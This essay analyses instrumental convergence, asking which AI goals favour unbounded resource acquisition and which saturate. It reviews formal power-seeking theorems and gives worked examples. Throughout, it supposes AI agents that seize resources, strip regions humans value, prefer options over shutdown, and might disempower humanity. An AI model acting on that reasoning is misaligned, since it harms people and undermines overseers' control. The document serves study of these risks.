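# Which objectives reward unbounded resource acquisition and which saturate quickly

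## Why resources help with most goals, and when they stop helping

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. Gathering resources is the standard example. Matter, energy, money and computing hardware are useful for almost any purpose, so according to the thesis, an agent that makes paperclips and one that calculates the digits of pi should both want more of them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have relied on this idea for nearly two decades because it implies that an AI system with a harmless-looking goal could compete with people for resources they need.

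The thesis implies that more resources are better than fewer, but not how much better. Some goals keep benefiting from extra resources however much the agent already has, while others can be almost fully achieved with a modest amount. Telling them apart takes some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants, and some facts about how much extra effort improves results on different tasks.

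A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a paperclip maker wants steel. Decision theorists describe final goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

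Suppose a paperclip maker can take 40 paperclips for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 or nothing. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, the toss has an expected utility of 50, compared with 40 for the certain option, so a maximiser takes the toss. Suppose instead that the agent wants only 40 paperclips, and gets a utility of one for having at least 40 and zero for having fewer. The toss then has an expected utility of one half, compared with one for the certain option, so a maximiser takes the 40 paperclips. Both agents want paperclips, but the shape of their utility functions determines whether they take risks to get more and how much they will pay for more steel.

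The last term is marginal return, meaning what one more unit of a resource adds, either to performance on a task or to the agent's utility. These can differ. For example, a second computer may make a chess program play slightly better, but the agent using the program may not value the improvement.

### The argument for acquiring more

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless something explicitly counteracted them. One is a drive to acquire resources. The best-known illustration is a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, warned that a robot with no goal except chess would try to steal resources. Almost all goals go better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and nothing in a chess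 goal counts against hurting whoever holds them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained that the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from others.

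The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain things would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately odd, such as maximising the number of paperclips, calculating decimals of pi and counting grains of sand. Bostrom concluded that even the pi calculator would, in many situations, have reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources.

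Bostrom gave two reasons why a machine might seek far more resources than it needs to run itself. He was replying to the suspicion that this idea projects a human habit onto machines, since people pile up wealth beyond their needs largely for status and influence, and a machine might have nobody to impress. His first reason was that an agent with mature technology can use almost any resource. More computation lets a mind run faster and for longer, and spare matter can become backup systems or perimeter defences. His second was that acquiring more could take little effort. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could begin the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so the extra resources are worth having even if they add little. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to compute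 better plans for the planet and to defend it.

Discounting the future would not stop such an agent either. Resources it gains in a hundred million years would count for almost nothing today, but so would the effort of launching a probe at that time. The discount shrinks both by roughly the same factor, so the agent keeps expanding.

This argument depends mostly on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom accepted that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understood.

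Later statements of the argument often leave out the conditions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, said in a single line that an agent with more resources will be better at achieving its end goals. They allowed for exceptions, mainly where other agents react to what the agent wants. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, repeats that an agent that only calculates digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources, but doesn't estimate what each addition would be worth to it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal analysis, finds some support for convergence on money, energy and compute, insofar as these make an agent more effective at any ends it might set itself.

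### From useful to worth pursuing

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to a conditional. An agent that wants to play chess well should seek extra resources if "having more resources helps you play better chess". But the benefit may be very small. If a second computer lets a chess program win one more game in a million, that gain may not justify buying the computer, let alone stealing the money for it.

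The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes this objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to seek it, because the time required is worth more than the money and the attempt might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources on the way to the shop, since that would only delay the milk. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article that defends the thesis, makes the compatible point that a strategy has to beat the available alternatives, of which doing nothing is usually the weakest. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets a traveller there, which is better than doing nothing, but it is still a mistake if someone else sells the same trip for $400.

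*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are usually combined: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that many agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the strongest. For example, Thorstad hopes to receive a monthly salary but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would be useful in both cases, but the robbery would harm other things Thorstad values, namely other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

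Thorstad uses the gap between these claims to cast doubt on arguments for catastrophe. The gap also raises a more constructive question about how many resources an agent with a particular goal would want, and how much it would give up to get more before it stopped. The informal case doesn't settle this.

### Three slopes and a stopping rule

For goals that an agent pursues mainly by thinking, resources work through a chain. Resources buy compute, meaning the amount of computation the agent can carry out. Compute buys performance on some task. Performance yields utility. Each link has a slope, which is how much the later quantity rises when the earlier one rises by a unit, and by the chain rule of calculus the slopes multiply:

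**marginal value of resources = (compute per unit of resources) × (performance per unit of compute) × (utility per unit of performance)**

If R is resources, C is compute, P is performance and U is utility, then dU/dR = C′(R) × P′(C) × U′(P). Because the three slopes are multiplied, one slope near zero can bring the product near zero even when the other two are steep.

The first slope depends on physics and prices. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, list time, energy, entropy and free energy as the physical resources that computational work requires, so an agent that wants more computation must find more of these or use them better. The second slope depends on the task and varies enormously between tasks, while the third depends on the agent. For some goals, most resources contribute to performance directly rather than through computation.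 A paperclip maker, for example, turns steel into paperclips and needs compute mostly for planning.

An agent has reason to keep acquiring resources as long as the expected utility it gains from one more unit exceeds the expected utility it loses in getting it, including through risk. It has reason to stop when the two are equal. For a single-minded paperclip maker, the losses come from the steel it uses up in getting more steel, the delay, and the chance that somebody switches it off for trying. Breaking the law matters to it only when doing so leads to such losses.

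Gallow therefore warns that when people say a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost, they are already assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent does not want. This seems right for costs like dishonesty or damage, which are costs only to agents that care about them. The warning applies less to opportunity cost. If better mining technology gets a paperclip maker more steel for each ton it invests, the opportunity cost of acquisition has fallen by the agent's own measure, and we can say so without assuming anything more about its desires.

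The stopping rule is ordinary economics, and parts of it already appear in the literature on AI. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rational system should divide resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility in each. The stopping rule extends this reasoning to the outside world by treating acquisition as another use for the resources the agent already has. In an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), each agent has a technology that converts units of a resource into utility, with a marginal product. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources have instrumental value when their expected benefits exceed their costs. They also give the limiting case. If an agent gains new options for free, and its old options stay as good as they were, the best expected utility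 it can attain will not fall, but it need not rise.

Applying the rule one unit at a time works only when marginal value declines steadily. If value arrives all at once at some threshold, an agent that looks one unit ahead may see no gain and never start, so it has to compare the total gain from reaching the threshold with everything it would give up to get there.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical task, one machine scores zero points and each doubling of the number of machines adds 10 points, so 2 machines score 10, 4 score 20 and 1,024 score 100. Each extra machine reduces utility by 0.01 units.

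Agent A values every point at one unit, so each doubling is worth 10 units to A, but each costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 512 machines to 1,024 costs 5.12 units, which is less than A gains. The next doubling would cost 10.24 units, which is more than A would gain, so A stops at 1,024 machines.

Agent B faces the same task and also values its first 10 points at 10 units, but each further 10 points is worth half as much as the previous 10. Going from 16 machines to 32 brings B 0.625 units and costs 0.16. Going from 32 to 64 would bring 0.3125 units and cost 0.32, so B stops at 32 machines, a thirty-second of A's total. At that point B has 19.375 of the 20 units it could ever get from points.

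Agent C values every point at one unit, as A does, but in C's task the first doubling adds 10 points and each later doubling adds half as many points as the one before. C's gains in utility are therefore 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, exactly like B's, and C also stops at 32 machines. Someone who only counted machines could not tell B and C apart, but the two would behave differently if both moved to a new task with better returns. B's restraint comes from its values, so it would persist on any task that B scores in the same way, whereas C's comes from the task, and C would buy 1,024 machines on A's task.

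Two more agents, D and E, complete the comparison. D values points as A and C do, and each new machine adds a full point, much as each new factory adds more paperclips. E works on A's task, but any score of 50 or more is worth 20 units to it, and any lower score is worth nothing. The table shows where each agent stops at the original price and at one-hundredth of that price.

| Agent | What points are worth | What more machines add | Stops at (0.01 per machine) | Stops at (0.0001 per machine) |
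|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One unit each | 10 points per doubling | 1,024 | 131,072 |
| B | Half as much for each further 10 points | 10 points per doubling | 32 | 512 |
| C | One unit each | Half as many points with each doubling | 32 | 512 |
| D | One unit each | One point per machine | Never | Never |
| E | 20 units for reaching 50 points | 10 points per doubling | 32 | 32 |

At the original price, B, C and E all stop at 32 machines, but they respond differently when machines get cheaper. B and C want 16 times as many. E wants no more, because it still needs 32 machines to get 50 points and a 51st point is worth nothing to it. A's demand increases 128-fold. If machines are treated as continuously divisible, A's demand is inversely proportional to the price, while B's and C's are inversely proportional to its square root.

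This shows how Bostrom's argument about easily built probes works. Diminishing returns slow an agent down, but it keeps acquiring resources if they keep getting easier to acquire. If acquiring them took no effort, B and C would never stop, since every doubling still adds something. In Arbital's precise version of this extreme case, an agent will use every joule it can reach if, for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has even slightly higher expected utility. If the goal is to keep a button pressed, raising the probability that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999 is enough to justify using up another star.

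So "unlimited" acquisition can mean quite different things. If machines were free, B and D would both take every one on offer. But D has a strong reason to want each extra machine and would keep buying even after a large rise in price, while B's reason is so weak that almost any drawback, including a small price, would outweigh it. Only D would put up with much trouble or danger to get more.

### Bounded, saturating and threshold goals

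It is tempting to conclude that a limited goal leads to limited acquisition. That depends on what kind of limit it is.

Bounded utility has an upper limit. B's is bounded, since no score could be worth more than 20 units to it. But an agent can approach its limit slowly. Imagine a paperclip maker whose utility can never exceed 1, and whose shortfall from 1 halves with every millionfold increase in paperclips. It is half a unit short with a million paperclips and still a quarter of a unit short with a trillion. Arbital uses 10^55 as an illustrative figure for the number of paperclips an unopposed agent could make from the stars within reach. Making that many would close nearly all of the remaining gap, so almost a quarter of this agent's maximum utility lies beyond its first trillion paperclips.

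Whether the objective saturates matters more for acquisition. In a saturating objective, the attainable value levels off, so resources beyond some amount add almost nothing. This can happen because utility is bounded, as in B, or because the task limits performance, as in C. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve, however valuable better play would be. In an open-ended objective, further resources always add appreciable value.

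Small changes in wording can move a goal from one class to the other. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible always has another digit to find, but an agent that wants the millionth digit has nothing left to compute once it knows that digit. The one-sentence version of Omohundro's argument is about playing good chess, and the quality of play may have a limit. The 2013 robot is instead rewarded for winning as many games as possible against good players, so even if it could not improve its play, it could win more games by playing on more boards.

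A threshold goal, such as having made one million paperclips, offers nothing more to gain once it is met. In theory this is the sharpest kind of saturation, and E's demand for machines did not change when the price fell. According to Arbital, an agent that takes only the minimum it needs would have to have both goals that a bounded effort can satisfy within bounded regions of space and time, and a utility function that includes a penalty for impact on the world or some similar restraint. Without the penalty, an agent that had reached its threshold would have no reason to take more resources, but also no reason to leave free ones alone.

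Doubt can then give an agent a reason to take more resources. E knew its own score, but real agents are seldom that certain. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly, and each check would add a little to its expected utility. The agent is acting on residual doubt, which is the probability, after a goal seems to be met, that it is not met or will not stay met. Because of this doubt, expected utility keeps rising slightly with resources where the table assumed it was flat, and even a slight rise is enough reason to acquire more if resources are easy enough to get.

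Rivals can also make acquiring resources less worthwhile or more so. They may already hold the resources, or may punish attempts to take them, which makes acquiring more harder. But competition can also add value to small gains in performance that would otherwise be nearly worthless. C stopped at 32 machines because another doubling would have added less than a third of a point. Suppose instead that the agent with the higher score wins a prize worth 20 units, and that a rival has as many machines as C. That fraction of a point could now decide who gets the prize, so both C and its rival have good reason to double again.

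## What the formal results on resource acquisition prove

The case for acquiring resources began as an informal argument. Several writers have since tried to prove it by modelling an agent and its choices mathematically and working out what a maximiser would do. Their models differ a good deal, but all start from the premise that free extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can reach, because the agent can ignore them.

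Let S be the set of options an agent has now, and let T be a larger set that contains all of S. If V(S) is the highest expected utility available in S, then V(T) ≥ V(S). For example, someone who can spend the evening at home or at the cinema loses nothing when a free concert becomes a third option. The inequality doesn't determine how much the agent gains, if anything. The concert may be wonderful, or it may be so dull that V(T) equals V(S). The inequality also requires the old options to stay exactly as they were, and some of the disputes below depend on whether they do.

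### Stripping a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a finite number of regions. Each region is in some state, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and each region's share determines what the agent can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect each other only through this common pool. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of the region has the same utility for it. Its only possible reason to act in such a region is to get resources for use elsewhere.

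The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that at every step returns all the resources the agent put in, and at some step produces extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate it with solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later. Their formal definition rules out even a temporary loss, so it fits a borrowed tool better than a solar panel. The agent therefore loses nothing, by definition, in getting the extra resources.

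Theorem 1 applies to a region the agent is indifferent to. If the region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by adding the cheap lunch to an optimal plan that leaves the region alone, which changes nothing the agent cares about. But the original plan was also optimal, and they do not specify which of several equally good plans the agent picks.

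Theorem 2 adds the condition that the extra resources make possible a plan strictly better than anything the agent could do without them. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. If its utility for the region can vary by at most Δu, and the extra resources raise its utility elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

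A hypothetical paperclip maker has enough steel in its workshop for 40 paperclips, and a nearby field holds enough loose steel for 60 more. If it values each paperclip at one unit of utility, the steel in the field is worth 60 units to it, and by Theorem 2 it collects the steel. If it wants only 40 paperclips, the extra steel gives it no better option, so Theorem 2 does not apply, and Theorem 1 implies only that collecting the steel is as good as leaving it. If disturbing the field lowered either maker's utility by 10 units, the one that wants as many paperclips as possible would still collect the steel, for a net gain of 50 units. The one that wants only 40 would leave the steel alone, even if the loss were only a millionth of a unit.

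Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If one region has no weight and the other regions contain a total of at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the neglected region.

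The condition about zeros matters because it guarantees that the agent can use all the energy in the neglected region. Without enough use for that energy, the agent has no reason to strip the region completely. Suppose the region has 100 bits and the agent starts with no energy. If the rest of the universe contains 100 zeros, the agent burns at least 99 bits. If the rest contains only three zeros, the agent needs three units of energy, and burning more would neither help nor harm it. If the rest is already all 1s, the agent needs no energy.

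Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general theorems prove that optimal plans take something from the region, and an agent that took one unit and stopped would satisfy them. This is weaker than their statement that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The model also leaves out one of the main reasons for acquiring resources in the informal argument, which is to think better, because the agent in the model already knows its best plan and doesn't need compute to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model represents computational resources only crudely, and suggest extending it to agents with limited reasoning.

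They reply to people who expect a powerful AI system to leave the Earth alone because space holds far more energy. An agent could use both, so anyone who claims it would spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet as well would use more resources than it yielded. They think this is implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. This is a good reply if the agent's goal is open-ended. If the goal saturates, the resources in space may already be enough, and the Earth's share would then add almost nothing.

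Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that we learn little from the theorems, since we already knew that an agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well. Designers could also give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. But weight alone would not protect the residents, because in the Bit Universe an agent that gives a region positive weight turns the region's bits into 1s or burns them, whatever the residents would prefer. The residents are safe only if the agent values roughly what they value, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't address how likely that is.

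The model's utility functions are already bounded, because all its sets are finite, and Theorems 2 and 3 still hold. So bounding the agent's utility function, one of the simple fixes Thorstad lists, helps only if it makes the gain from extra resources smaller than the agent's concern for the region it would take them from.

### What "most goals" means

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent whose goal is known. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), asked what can be said when it isn't. Thorstad sets out a simplified version of their model, in which every action has a certain result. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and a discount factor γ, which is less than one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function plays the part of the final goal. The power of a state s is the average, over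 the reward functions the agent might have, of the best value it could attain from there:

**Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]**

Here V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches one.

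There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues based theirs on symmetry. They start with any reward function, or any probability distribution over a finite number of them, and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. One option is better for most goals if, whichever reward function or distribution they start with, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. They proved that one state has at least as much power as another, for most goals in this sense, if the futures available from it include a copy of those available from the other, meaning the same pattern with the states relabelled. They also proved that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal, provided the agent cannot reach either set by some other route.

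For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two spots, A or B. The agent is so patient that only the permanent state matters to it. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three permanent states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent prefers the room in the other four. If the room had nine spots instead of two, the agent would prefer it in nine out of ten reward assignments.

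If the rewards are instead 2.998, 2.999 and 3, the agent still prefers the room in four of the six shuffles, but the room's average advantage over shutdown falls from 0.67 to 0.00067. Suppose entering the room also carries a penalty of 0.01, which the theorems do not consider. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the penalty does not change the agent's choice in any shuffle. With the closely spaced rewards, the agent shuts down in all six. Counting shuffles without the penalty cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards, because the count depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the distances between them.

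The theorems also concern keeping options open, which is not the same as gathering resources. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

Thorstad's main objection is to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander around but never leave, doing something like counting sheep in each one. If Dreamland is big enough, its futures include a copy of all those available elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders could accept this, but then offering agents a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to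 what agents will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

A defender of the symmetry argument could naturally reply that two states should count separately only if agents could plausibly value them differently. A thousand ways of counting sheep would then count as roughly one state, while a thousand things to build with a thousand tons of steel might count as many. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing something about what agents want, which the appeal to symmetry was supposed to make unnecessary.

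### Three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the environment. The agent faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent has more power at points in the tree where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes.

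Tarsney then considers an agent with a random utility function. The random process favours no outcome over any other and rules out no pattern of preferences, except that it almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally. Suppose such an agent chooses between two positions, one of which has more power according to some ranking. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability one. Tarsney examined four rankings:

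| Ranking | One position has more power than another if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the inclusion test once the outcomes are relabelled | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It meets the interiority test once the outcomes are relabelled | Strict |

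To see how inclusion works, suppose an agent can secure outcome A or B, and may move to a position where it can also secure C. If it never values two outcomes equally, C is its favourite one time in three, and it then prefers the new position. When A or B is its favourite, the two positions are equally good, and Tarsney assumes that the agent picks between them at random. So it moves with a probability of two thirds, but half of that probability comes from random choices by agents that gain nothing by moving.

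Tarsney connects resources with the interiority ranking. If extra money, energy or compute raises an agent's chance of success whatever its goal, it widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, so any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will want it. Tarsney calls this connection somewhat tenuous, because the assumption that a resource helps with every possible goal is a considerable idealisation. Real choices also tend to close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position will rarely include everything another offers.

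Even absolute convergence does not show how strong an agent's reason to acquire resources is. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent without resources gets each with probability one third. A small grant would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.34, and a large grant would let it raise any one to 0.98, with the rest split equally between the others. Both grants extend its options in every direction, so a random agent would accept either with probability one. But if the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the small grant is worth less than 0.01 to it and the large one about 0.65. Tarsney points out that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get such an improvement. If failure means a utility of 0, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 2% for the small grant and 66% for the large one.

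Tarsney also proved that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and still be convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position the agent can eliminate any outcome it chooses, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one third. In another it can raise the probability of any outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with one sixth. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless does better in the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless does better in the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on whether agents tend to be "easy to please" or "hard to please", as Tarsney puts it. An agent with a modest threshold goal is easy to please, since many different outcomes satisfy it completely,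 and it wants power mostly as insurance against the few that don't.

Tarsney expects the results to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser can do better, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The difficulty of ranking positions then largely disappears, because one option is better than almost all others for almost every agent. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, so convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

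In this case, we can also roughly estimate how much an agent would gain from absolute power. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, an agent that already expects 0.3 stands to gain 0.7, while one that already expects 0.999 stands to gain 0.001. Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power means giving up a lot of utility. An agent with a saturating objective may well be one of these exceptions, unless it would give up almost no utility by trying.

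### Biases without guarantees

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. A large part of the disagreement comes from how finely the models describe outcomes. In Tarsney's trees, an agent can reach the same outcome with or without extra resources. Gallow's outcomes include the agent's own choices, so calculating a million digits of pi after seizing a computer is a different outcome from calculating them without seizing it, and the agent may prefer either. Acquiring resources therefore changes the old options, and the inequality V(T) ≥ V(S) doesn't apply. Gallow adds that even having more options can be a drawback, because choosing among them takes more deliberation and other agents may resent the extra options.

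Which description is better depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney's coarser outcomes seem right for an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end, because the route makes no difference to it. Gallow's finer outcomes suit an agent that also cares about its own conduct. Gallow draws desires at random from all possible desires, which will nearly always produce an agent of this kind.

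Gallow assumes that how well a possible world satisfies a random agent's desires has the same average for every world, is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it, and is independent of how well any other world satisfies them. It follows that, for any two acts, such as gathering steel and not gathering it, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more acts, the odds of choosing each can differ. If the desires also follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act has one certain result, a random agent may love or hate it, whereas the value of an act with many possible results is an average over them and tends to be near the middle. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the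 agent chooses the three available acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance than the alternatives.

An agent with random preferences is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, today's is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. But having more choices later doesn't always mean having more safety or more resources. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A random agent is biased towards playing because that can lead to many further choices, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing it.

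The remaining bias is towards keeping one's current desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes whether instrumental rationality requires this. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. A bias also need not make any particular act likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

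The best reply to the even-odds result came from a commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper. The result compares two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. For example, an agent that takes ten steps of 0.01 can shift some quantity by 0.1. If it spends the first step improving its tools, the other nine steps can be ten times as large, for a total shift of 0.9. Any one plan that starts with better tools may suit no more agents than any one plan that doesn't. Yet an agent that wants a shift of more than 0.81 has to improve its tools first, because taking even one ordinary step beforehand would limit the total to 0.81. If most agents want changes that large, most of the best plans start with improving tools.

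Gallow answered that two biases have opposite effects here. More plans include a step that opens up further choices, but such plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a version that involved no chance and offered the same number of actions either way, so that neither bias would apply.

The commenter seems to be right. Gallow's own game with ten prizes has the same structure. No single plan to wait for a particular prize is more likely to be best than taking today's prize, but nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. However, the commenter's reply depends on most agents wanting large changes. An agent that wants a shift of 0.05 can finish in five ordinary steps and doesn't need better tools.

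### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's distinction between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity applies to the theorems as well as to the informal argument. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad notes that an agent that wanted to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea would also seek this kind of power. Whether such an agent would disempower anyone by getting enough power depends on what it wants the power for and how much would satisfy it.

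Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point by comparing AI systems with nation-states. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 3, this value is Δu, and the state holds back only while the gain from conquest is smaller than Δu. So the comparison is reassuring only if the gains level off or the concern for others is large, and neither side's theorems determine whether either condition holds.

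Thorstad also doubts that shuffled reward functions tell us much about the AI systems people will build. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder would create more shuffles that favour crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Upbringing rules out most of these shuffles in people, and Thorstad expects training to do something similar for AI systems.

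Tarsney replies that the worry rests on three claims, none of which assumes that training will fail: agents seek power by default, developers cannot be very confident before deployment that training has removed this tendency, and a superhuman agent that values power would pose catastrophic risks. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to justify worry. This is a fair reply to Gallow's remark that a bias toward seeking power does not make it likely, because people take precautions against disasters that are much less likely than not. But it shifts the argument from the theorems to how reliably training shapes goals. Tarsney says that the paper does not defend the claim that alignment is difficult, and that the goals of actual AI systems may be far from random.

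Some agents might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney thinks this possibility rules out absolute convergence, since an agent with a strong enough aversion would refuse power however useful it was. Strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than a desire for it.

### How much a larger set of options is worth

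The most an agent should give up for a larger set of options is V(T) − V(S). The theorems prove only that this difference is not negative or, with stronger assumptions, that it is positive. Tarsney leaves calculating exact probabilities to later work, and notes that it would require precise assumptions about how agents' utilities are distributed. He thinks the most interesting case would be an agent with only a limited chance of gaining power and a lot to lose if it fails.

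A simple calculation shows how much the results depend on those assumptions. Suppose an agent can secure any one outcome from a list, and that its utility for each outcome is an independent random number. The numbers are either spread evenly between 0 and 1 or drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no upper limit but makes high values increasingly rare. The table gives the average utility of the best outcome on the list in each case.

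| Outcomes to choose from | Utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.93 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.19 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 5.88 |

In both versions, doubling the list gives the agent an even chance of finding something better than it had before. In the first version, doubling raises the utility of the best outcome by an average of 0.043 when the list has 10 outcomes, but by only 0.005 when it has 100. In the second, the average gain is about 0.7 each time. If each doubling also reduced utility by 0.01, an agent that started with 10 outcomes and went by these averages would stop at 80 in the first version and keep doubling indefinitely in the second.

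## How the shape of a goal sets its demand for resources

An agent's utility function determines how much extra resources are worth to it. Let R be the share of all reachable resources that the agent controls, from 0 to 1, and let u(R) be its utility from that share. With a linear utility function, u(R) = R, every extra unit of resources adds the same utility. A paperclip maker has a function like this if it values every paperclip equally and always gets the same number of paperclips from a ton of steel.

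A logarithmic function, such as u(R) = ln(1 + R/0.001), is concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, but total utility would still grow without limit if resources did. The smooth function u(R) = R/(R + 0.001) is bounded. It approaches 1 without reaching it, and equals 0.5 when the agent controls a thousandth of all resources. For a threshold goal, u(R) = 1 if R is at least some threshold T, and u(R) = 0 otherwise.

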